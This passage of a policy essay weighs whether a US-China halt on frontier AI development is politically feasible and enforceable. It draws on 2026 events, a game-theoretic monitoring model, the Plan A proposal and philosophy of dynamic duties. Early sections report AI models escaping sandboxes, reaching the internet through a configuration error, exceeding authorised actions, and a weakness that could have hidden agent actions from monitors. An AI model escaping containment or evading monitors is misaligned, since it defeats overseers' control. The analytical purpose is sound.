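The incidents gave regulators and diplomats specific events to respond to. The FTC began investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would likely use their planned warning channel if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other.

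But none of the incidents caused a disaster, and the companies responded by repairing their defences. Successful repairs could persuade a government that developers can handle escapes and that a halt is less necessary. A supporter of a halt would answer that the next escape may involve a more capable system. The incidents support both readings, which is one reason they have not produced a political majority for a halt.

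### Companies that paused

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test it. The company paused training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

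During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, finding previously unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network security and said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while evading its monitors. It resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

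OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

These decisions are evidence that a leading company can stop its most important work within days and give up a planned product. That was much less clear in 2023, when the laboratories carried on after the open letter. But the pause lasted only eleven days, about 6% of the six months that Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up with a paused United States. A company can take a break that short without losing its lead, so the pause is weak evidence about whether anyone would accept one that lasted years.

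OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger had passed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had found weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two rival governments could not rely on a halt that one side could end without outside verification.

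### From solo pledges to conditional ones

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it adopted a policy under which it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the whole industry to slow down.

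Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

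The dropped pledge is consistent with the essay, since Anthropic will no longer promise to stop alone but says it wants everyone to slow down together. For an international halt, this conditional offer is more useful than a pledge to stop alone, because a treaty would make rivals slow down too. It is also easier to make, since a company that offers to slow down only if all its rivals do may never have to. The one step these companies promised to take without waiting for others, using outside evaluators, does not slow development.

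### What the White House accord requires

American policy has become less demanding since 2023. In October of that year President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 he set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before their release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The September accord is also voluntary.

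The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor models during training and use, keep an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors to test it, and have a committee of independent directors review the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

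Its first results are mostly deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set them, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls.
- By the same date, each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

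Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. At its first meeting it commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState.

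None of this limits how capable a model may become, and it doesn't apply to companies that did not sign. It might still help a later halt a little, because a company with working monitors and an experienced auditor would be easier to inspect. But each company hires its own auditor, and a halt would need inspectors whom rival governments also trusted.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI risk in May 2024 and did not resume them until September 2026, this time within their trade negotiations. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), calls that session the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. Having finance and trade officials in charge gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths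 could interrupt the talks.

The channel for reporting AI incidents had no starting date when the White House announced it, and neither the US nor China had explained which incidents would count or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House statement. Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, then agree with the other on how serious an incident must be to count. Such a reporting system would also be useful for a halt.

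The White House had said that the next exchange would take place by November. On 21 November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Because the report appeared before that date, it shows only that the exchange was planned. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between them.

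Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against its safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations would count as major.

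Experts disagree about how much further the talks can go. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States has an advantage, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. China's official position leaves room for more. A foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue dialogue with Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing might therefore be less willing to accept a halt run by a council of two, as in the MIRI draft, than one under the UN.

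### Whether a halt has become steadily harder to agree

The table compares each limit in 2023 and at the end of 2026. "Tightened" means the limit makes a halt harder than it did in 2023.

| Limit | In 2023 | In late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment that assumes progress | Far below the $410 billion that four large companies spent in 2025 | About $725 billion planned for the year | Tightened |
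| Dependence of businesses on AI | Generative AI was new to most firms | 40% of the largest firms are expanding their use of agents, but few more firms report an effect on profits | Tightened, though still shallow |
| Company influence | Laboratories ignored a call to pause | Six companies agree their own obligations with the president | Tightened |
| Companies' willingness to slow | Anthropic promised to pause alone if safeguards were inadequate | Two OpenAI pauses and a call for a joint slowdown, but no Anthropic pledge | Loosened, if rivals also slow |
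| Public and legislative opinion | An open letter from researchers and technology experts | At least one member of Congress urges a pause | Probably loosened, on thin evidence |
| American policy | Compulsory reports on the largest training runs | A voluntary accord and a president opposed to controls | Tightened |
| Refusal of verification | No official talks on AI | Talks on incidents and testing, with no checks | Loosened slightly |
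| Weak enforcement | No agreement to enforce | No agreement to enforce | Unchanged |
| Number of countries involved | The United States and China led | They still lead, but more countries hold chips | Tightened slightly |
| Risk of great-power conflict | Strained relations, one meeting between the presidents | Three meetings and a truce, with a dispute over chips | Loosened for now |

The political feasibility of a halt has not fallen steadily. The limits imposed by investment and company influence have tightened throughout, but several others have tightened and loosened. American policy became stricter in 2023 and looser in 2025, and in 2026 Trump added voluntary commitments. Talks with China began, lapsed and began again. The invented example used a 0.2 chance that both governments decide on a halt. The record doesn't give the real figure, which is probably much lower while Trump opposes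 controls, but the incidents and the renewed talks are reasons to think it rose during 2026.

The changes that favour a halt are easier to reverse than those that hinder it. Anthropic dropped a pledge with a single policy change, OpenAI ended its pause when it chose to, and a new president or a trade dispute could end the dialogue. Data centres and the investors who paid for them are harder to remove.

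A halt remains politically possible despite that asymmetry. The money at stake makes a halt more expensive, but governments decide whether to accept that expense, and a serious accident could change their minds much faster than companies can build data centres. The political limits are therefore likely to loosen suddenly, if at all. A government that then wanted a halt would have little time to prepare and would have to rely on the inspectors, chip registers and contacts with its rival that already existed.

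## How long a halt could hold once agreed

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a halt is expected to need decades. If the United States and China agreed to one, each government would keep to it only while it believed it could catch a cheating rival in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a November preprint by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, models how that belief would change over the life of an agreement. Its main result is that a halt gets harder to keep every month, even if nobody breaks it, because both countries keep accumulating chips.

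### Catching up with a frozen frontier

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The halt begins when the leader's systems can automate machine-learning engineering, which is later than MIRI wants to stop. Both countries then stop developing more capable systems but continue doing safety research and serving customers. As long as both comply, the gap between them stays the same.

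A follower that cheats makes progress in two ways. It does its own research at speed a, and it learns from the leader's existing work, which closes a fraction δ (delta) of the remaining gap each month. Gan calls the second process diffusion. It fades as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. If the gap is G₀ when the follower starts and the leader stands still, the follower catches up after T* months:

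T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

ln is the natural logarithm, and u compares how fast the follower learns from the leader with how fast it advances on its own. With u at 3.92 and δ at 0.133, T* is 12 months. A follower six months behind needs a year to catch up because the learning that supplies about 80% of its speed at the start runs out. Gan takes the six-month and 12-month figures from estimates by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI.

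During the halt G₀ and δ don't change, but a grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling a laboratory's compute doubles the speed of its research, so a doubles every year. In the formula, that cuts T* from 12 months to about 8.2 after one year and 5.1 after two. In Gan's full model, where the follower also speeds up while it is catching up, T* falls to 8.61 and 5.74 months. Monitoring only the gap in capability would not reveal this decline.

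The response window, w, is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, which is zero in the baseline. An inspection rule that works at the start of a halt can therefore fail later. If a follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met a standard of detection within one year, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

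### How much monitoring is enough

For each country the model has four possible outcomes, and a number for how good each one is:

- C, if both countries halt
- B, if it secretly advances and the rival doesn't respond in time
- R, if both race
- S, if it waits while the rival advances

The payoffs are ordered B > C > R > S, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a joint halt to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

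In Gan's baseline, survival is worth 1 and strategic control over AI is worth 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country's expected payoff is therefore C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets B = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

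Monitoring has an intensity m, the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect an ongoing violation. The chance that they catch a cheat within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat caught in time gets R, because the other country resumes development, and one who escapes gets B. Cheating stops paying when

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln((B − R) ÷ (C − R))

The symbol ξ (xi) represents how tempting it is to cheat. In the baseline it is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. Since the window w is in the denominator, halving it doubles the monitoring needed.

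Monitoring also costs something. If each unit of m costs a country η (eta), it will join only if C − ηm is at least R, which means m can be no higher than (C − R) ÷ η. With η at 27 that is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is supportable, in the sense that two self-interested governments could both join and keep it, only if

ξ ÷ w ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

The condition has to hold for both countries. Gan sets the window for a secret advance by the leader at 12 months throughout, so the result depends on the follower's shrinking window. The shortest window that satisfies the condition is 0.383 × 27 ÷ 1.5, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

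| Months into the halt | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Most that countries will pay for | Supportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither government would accept the burden. Even before then, the model shows only that cooperation is possible, because a race in which each side expects the other to cheat is also an equilibrium.

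At the start of the halt, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would catch a violation in time only 32% of the time. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Holding that chance of success to 10% would take ln 10 ÷ 12, or 0.19, findings a month, more than three times what the two countries would pay for. Scher and colleagues say a halt could not tolerate a single successful violation, so Gan's baseline agreement fails their standard on the first day.

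### What moves the date

| Change to the baseline | Last month the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The treaty requires equal safety research from both | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
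| The leader's own chance to cheat also grows with compute | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

The 31.8-month figure comes from the 36-month length of the halt in Gan's model. With 4.2 months left, a side that cheated could no longer catch up before both sides resumed development. For a five-year halt with monitoring at half the cost, the same equations give a limit of about month 37.

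Equal safety research helps without changing how fast anyone could catch up. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under a 36-month halt by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the assumed 10% chance raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, so each government has more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for inspections. This gain disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

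The case of closely matched rivals is the most worrying for a real halt. In Gan's model, the follower depends heavily on diffusion, and its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would let that agreement start, but by Gan's formula it would last about five months.

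Gan tests followers whose research speed corresponds to roughly 7% and 18% of the leader's compute, and their agreements end at months 8.0 and 2.5, respectively. China falls between them, with about a seventh as much compute as the United States on Epoch AI's figures for where compute has gone since 2022. National totals are a crude guide, since Chinese chips are spread over many companies and uses. Still, the headline figure of 18.9 months is probably for a weaker rival than China.

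### When the threat to resume is not believable

The only punishment in Gan's game is that the other country resumes developing AI. This deters cheating only if the other country would actually resume, so R must be higher than S. In the baseline, R is 1 and S is 0.6.

But the baseline risks are much lower than in the scenario from which Gan takes other numbers. In that scenario, a race from the start of the halt ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, and a 36-month halt cuts this to 2.3%. (Both figures assume that the first country to finish removes the danger for everyone. If each country's programme runs to completion, a 24-month halt still leaves a 79% risk.) Facing an 80% risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

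In this variant, safety research during the halt gradually makes a race more survivable. The threat to resume becomes believable only after 6.1 months, and until then nothing in the model would hold the agreement together. After that, the agreement can be sustained until month 10.4, when the shrinking window ends it.

Lower risk creates the opposite problem. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day, but governments won't pay much for inspections because avoiding a race is worth less. The agreement is supportable only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

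The MIRI draft includes other punishments, from sanctions to bombing a violator's facilities. If these cut a caught violator's payoff from 1 to 0, ξ would fall to 0.25, the critical window would shrink to 4.4 months, and the baseline agreement would last until about month 31. But a government would then have to believe that its rival would carry out a military strike, which may be less credible than a threat to resume research.

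### How much weight the numbers can bear

These dates are not forecasts. Gan states that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The catch-up times are based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan uses one main calibration, with variations around it. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and reports checking all the output himself.

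Some of the simplifications make an agreement look stronger. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and the cost of monitoring leaves out the secrets they might learn. Others make it look weaker. The follower cheats with its whole research programme, whereas under a treaty that registered chips it could cheat only with chips it had hidden. The game also covers one decision at a time, and Gan notes that governments expecting to renew an agreement many times would have more to lose by breaking it.

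A deeper problem is that the model counts a cheat as winning once it passes the point where the leader stopped. But in the same calibration, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If getting there first is what matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and month 18.9 has no special meaning.

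The direction of the result is much more certain than the date. Gan proves that catch-up time falls towards zero as long as research compute grows at any positive rate and the frontier stays frozen. Doubling the period between the two AI milestones from 18 to 36 months moves the date only from 18.9 to 19.1.

### If the agreement also limits chips

That proof depends on compute growing, so a halt that also stopped compute growth would remove this particular limit. With growth set to zero in Gan's equations, the follower takes about 15 months to catch up no matter how late it starts, more than twice the critical window of 6.89 months.

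The choice between the MIRI draft, which keeps chip production going, and the hardwired pause, which limits it to inference-only chips, depends partly on the length of the halt. Gan's model supports the MIRI draft for a one-year halt, since the window is still 8.61 months after 12 months of growth, but the case for limiting production is much stronger for a halt lasting decades.

Limits on chips would not by themselves guarantee that a halt held. The model ties the speed of research to compute, but a cheat could also use discoveries from permitted research during the halt. Inference-only chips would still add to a cheat's research capacity if AI systems did much of the research, because the chips could run those systems. Hidden chips also matter more when there are fewer legal ones. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would pose little threat to governments that had vastly more compute to defend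 themselves with, but it might be a real advantage in a world that had stopped making chips.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

The most detailed proposal that lets compute grow is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040*, the project's announcement, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A is a year-by-year scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

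For most of the decade, Plan A is a managed slowdown. By Gan's account, the two governments agree in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Before the pause, companies keep training models in data centres that both countries audit, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario. During the pause, millions or billions of AI systems at the level of top human experts work on alignment.

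In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects a complete and permanent pause to fall apart within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. Alexander gives several reasons for finishing sooner. He argues that arms agreements don't last, since the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely made it two years. The plan estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Alexander also cites the steady improvement of chips and algorithms.

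Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's baseline. Its compute grows only about 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year between 2034 and 2040, compared with fourfold in Gan's. With growth in the middle of that range and everything else unchanged, Gan's agreement would last a little over five years. But Plan A also makes all algorithms public and brings China much closer to the United States in compute, and agreements between close rivals hold for less time.

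Compute grows much faster before 2034. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that it rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. *Plan A* estimates that ten times the compute makes a runaway loop of AI improving AI about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. A cheat could also immediately use every published algorithm whose use the deal had banned. Gan assumes that compute speeds up research less than this, so under *Plan A*'s estimates a window would close even faster than in his model.

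Plan A answers this with a threat to destroy compute. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and nearly all Chinese ones would be in Canada, within America's. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. Forethought doubts that anyone would detect a violation and act on it within days, and doubts even more that governments would choose to act. If the United States cheated, China would have to accept losing its own data centres, factories and robots as well as destroying America's, while the United States might already have copied its best models elsewhere. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide to bomb data centres without human approval. Many governments would find that as frightening as the original danger.

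Forethought leans towards the reverse plan, which bans new compute and new chip factories and lets software improve slowly. Governments could add hardware later if that turned out to be safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy existing hardware. The main drawback is that AI systems are probably easier to oversee when their capability gains come from extra compute rather than new methods. A full halt would stop both kinds of gain, so this drawback largely disappears and the case for limiting chips is stronger than it is for Plan A.

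### Terms for ending a halt

Earlier agreements offer little guidance on how a halt should end if it succeeds. Finke (2026), in the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared eight sets of them, including the nuclear, biological and ozone treaties, and found none that specified when its purpose would count as achieved. The agreements mostly regulate how a state leaves early. The usual clause lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea used the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States used the one in the treaty limiting missile defences, which it left in 2002.

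Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to build a frontier data centre. Finke includes this clause because a country outside the agreement might start to catch up, and would omit it if there were no such country.

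The MIRI draft makes leaving harder by requiring twelve months' notice and the surrender of large clusters. Finke's survey suggests why governments might refuse these terms, since they usually want a plausible way out. But the four months in Finke's clause is short if the departing state has prepared in secret, because the remaining party would start behind despite learning of the departure on the day of the notice. The clause is therefore safe only with good monitoring.

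A fixed end date can also deter cheating, because a cheat gains nothing if the halt is due to end before it could catch up. In Gan's baseline, a halt of just under a year is therefore safe even if nobody monitors it. After that first year, an extension would be safe without monitoring only if it were shorter than 8.61 months. This protection depends on governments believing in the end date, and it disappears if they expect endless extensions. But Finke warns that if they expect none, developers will spend the last months preparing to race.

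The two proposals also differ in what happens if the parties deadlock. Finke's limits lapse after five years unless the parties agree on what comes next, so a government that wants to race can end them by rejecting every successor agreement. The MIRI halt continues until the parties agree that it is safe to end it, so a government that never wants to resume development can prolong it by withholding agreement.

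## Whether there is a duty to keep a halt possible

Neither the American nor the Chinese government currently wants a halt, but companies are already building the data centres, publishing the methods and releasing the models that would determine whether a later halt could work. If a halt may one day be necessary, governments and others might owe it to the people at risk to keep one possible, even if it never happens. This idea is based on Pablo Gilabert's account of dynamic duties, which are duties to change circumstances so that people can later do what is hard or impossible now.

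### Gilabert's dynamic approach

Gilabert developed the approach to answer the complaint that ambitious ideals of social justice are unrealistic. He keeps the ideal and asks how people could become able to reach it. Some philosophers instead lower the ideal, which risks accepting an unjust status quo. Others reply that feasibility has no bearing on what justice demands, which gives people no guidance on how to act. Gilabert writes about social justice but thinks the same reasoning applies to morality more generally.

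He distinguishes two kinds of judgement about what people ought to do. An evaluative judgement is about what they ought to bring about if it were feasible. A prescriptive judgement is about what they ought to do under the constraints they actually face. His example compares three economies:

- a deregulated, competitive economy
- one that also helps people from poorer backgrounds develop their talents, for instance through good public schools
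- one that does this and also tops up the wages of less talented workers

Someone who thinks it unfair to be worse off through no fault of one's own will rank the economy with topped-up wages highest, even if nobody can achieve it. In that case, they should aim for the economy with good schools. But the ranking still matters, because wage top-ups may become feasible later, and people who keep them in mind will look for ways to make them feasible.

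Many people could accept that if AI development were about to kill everyone and governments could stop it, they ought to. This leaves open what governments should do in 2026, when they may be unable to stop it.

A hard constraint cancels a prescription, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, while a soft constraint can at most weaken it. Gilabert illustrates the difficulty with the example of Celeste, a talented party leader who has long held power. She could step down in favour of Delia, who shares her commitments but is less able. At her best, Celeste would achieve more for social justice than Delia, but she has good reason to fear that she is more likely than Delia to become corrupt.

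Gilabert is drawn to both answers. Ignoring the likelihood of failure would be naive idealism, the pursuit of desirable goals that have almost no chance of success. Treating Celeste's weakness as fixed would be conservative realism, the acceptance of a bad situation that people could change. Even if Celeste is right to step down, she should still strengthen her resolve and press for party rules that make corruption less tempting. A government could likewise be right not to attempt a halt this year and still owe some effort to make one achievable.

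Gilabert calls this kind of obligation a dynamic duty. His example is workers who first campaigned for the vote and then used it to win minimum pay, shorter hours and safer workplaces.

### Gaining a power and keeping one

The workers gained a new power, whereas the worry about AI is that governments will lose one they already have. Gilabert says his paper concentrates on gains. In a note, he acknowledges that people may also have duties to reduce their own power, perhaps by eliminating nuclear arsenals. He never explicitly discusses a duty to prevent a loss of power.

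However, his definition of dynamic power is broad enough to include one. An agent has this power to the extent that it can determine whether circumstances change in ways that make it more or less able to bring about an outcome. A government that can prevent such a change has that kind of control.

In another version of his story, Celeste can join a coalition dominated by a less progressive party. The coalition would win the next election and pass modest reforms, but deeper reforms would then become very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If she builds up her own party instead, she could lead a later coalition that goes much further. She refuses partly to keep that possibility open.

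Whether an action counts as a gain also depends on what it is compared with. A precaution that keeps the chance of a successful halt at 30% achieves nothing compared with today. But if the chance would otherwise fall to 20%, the precaution is worth as much as one that raises the chance to 30% when it would otherwise have stayed at 20%.

The two cases still differ in timing and blame. Workers who put off their campaign for a year could start it the next year, but a company that publishes a model's weights can never take them back. It may be nobody's fault that people never had a power, but the option to halt shrinks partly because of choices by identifiable companies and governments. Most people think it worse to destroy something others may need than to fail to create it, so the duty to keep a halt possible may be the stronger of the two.

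Southwood and Wiens, in *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, define dynamic duties more narrowly, as duties both to change the circumstances and then to achieve the outcome. In their example, someone who earns too little to give $1,000 a month to Oxfam may have a dynamic duty to find a better-paid job and then give the money. A dynamic duty of this kind concerning AI would include a duty to halt, which many people who want to keep the option of halting would reject. The duty to keep a halt possible is more like that of a building's owner, who must keep the fire exits clear but has no duty to evacuate the building until there is a fire.

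### The argument in premises

The argument for a duty to keep the option has four premises:

1. A halt may one day be morally necessary.
2. A halt is becoming less feasible because of changes that people can influence.
3. Action now can slow those changes at modest cost.
4. When something that may become necessary is getting harder to do, those who can slow the loss at modest cost have a duty to do so.

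If all four premises are true, the people who can slow the loss of the option to halt have a duty to act now. Barnett also argues for preserving the option, but he doesn't call this a duty. He thinks the option is valuable even to governments that see no case for restrictions today, and that they could preserve it at relatively small cost. The fourth premise turns this advice into an obligation. The premise is plausible because people already accept it for fire exits and flood defences, but more important duties can override the one it supports.

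### Whether a halt may ever be necessary

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks there is quite a strong case for "building the brakes", so that restraint is available if the evidence of risk gets stronger. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues that anyone who accepts that humanity might survive some realistic futures only by restraining AI, and who still opposes restraint, is in effect planning to die in those futures. Some people think that losing control of AI is too far-fetched to plan for, and they could add that nobody can preserve every option they might conceivably want. Carlsmith suggests asking them what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds about the risk.

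The premise requires only that the risk be too large to ignore, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a halt becomes necessary, and a 50% chance that governments then attempt one. Suppose also that precautions taken now would raise the attempt's chance of success from 20% to 25%. They would then raise the chance of a successful, necessary halt by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. By this calculation, the precautions are worth taking if such a halt would avert a loss more than 400 times their cost, and human extinction would easily be a loss that large.

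But the same precautions would also help governments carry out a halt that nobody needed. Suppose that in the other 90% of cases governments attempt a halt 5% of the time. The precautions then raise the chance of a successful but needless halt by 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00225, almost as much. So the argument also depends on a necessary halt preventing much more harm than a needless one would cause. That is plausible if the alternative to a necessary halt is extinction, but less plausible if a needless halt could last for decades.

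Opponents of a halt have some reason to doubt that keeping one possible is a neutral precaution, because MIRI recommends in a summary of its research that humanity develop an "off switch" and then probably use it for a long-term halt.

Nobody knows the real probabilities. Gilabert suggests that when people cannot estimate probabilities and the stakes are extremely high, it may be right to choose the path whose worst outcome is least bad. This seems to favour keeping a halt possible, since it is hard to think of a worse outcome than extinction. But critics may fear that a government that controls the world's computing power could impose a permanent tyranny, which some would consider nearly as bad.

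### Whether people can influence the decline

Some of the political limits eased in 2026, but a halt can become harder to enforce even while governments become more willing to agree to one, as in the invented example.

The objection that people cannot influence the changes that matter most is harder to answer. Chip registers do not slow improvements in training methods. Restrictions on research might, but they are a large part of a halt, so a government that imposed them would be doing much more than keeping a halt possible.

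Still, people can influence how much damage better methods do. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement last about 13 months longer, even though compute grows just as fast. Governments that develop cheaper monitoring would therefore slow the loss but not prevent it, and the argument requires only that they can slow it.

Nobody knows how quickly a halt is becoming less feasible, but this uncertainty does not remove the duty to keep one possible. Gilabert treats ignorance as a soft constraint that people may have a dynamic duty to overcome. Governments that are unsure how many chips are missing or how quickly methods improve could find out more, and the information would be useful even if they never wanted a halt.

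### Whether the cost is modest

A halt would be expensive, as Scher and colleagues admit, but most of the expense would come from carrying it out. To keep a halt possible, a government could register chips and train inspectors without stopping any company from building a better model.

Preparing for a halt also has risks, though. Carlsmith worries that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power, give an advantage to authoritarian governments, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Power could start to concentrate before a halt, because a government with a register of chips knows who can do what with computers. Gilabert warns that a step towards a good outcome may violate people's rights, become self-perpetuating, or lead to catastrophe, and he rejects some strategies of "one step backward, two steps forward" for that reason. The duty therefore cannot cover every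 measure that would make a halt easier, and Gilabert's reasoning might rule out a register that its operators could use against political opponents.

The most serious objection is that governments may lose the option of a halt once anyone builds a model that Barnett would call catastrophically dangerous, which includes any model that could greatly help in building a more dangerous one. To keep the option fully intact, governments would have to stop developers before that point, which is more than a modest burden because it would effectively be a halt.

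The third premise therefore holds for measures such as tracking chips and preparing inspectors, which leave companies free to continue, but not for a ban on the next model, even if that model would do more than anything else to make a halt impossible. As AI systems take over more of AI research, the less restrictive measures will do less to keep a halt possible. Justifying the more restrictive ones would require a much higher estimate of the danger, and with an estimate that high, the argument for keeping a halt possible would be close to an argument for halting.

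### Who owes the duty

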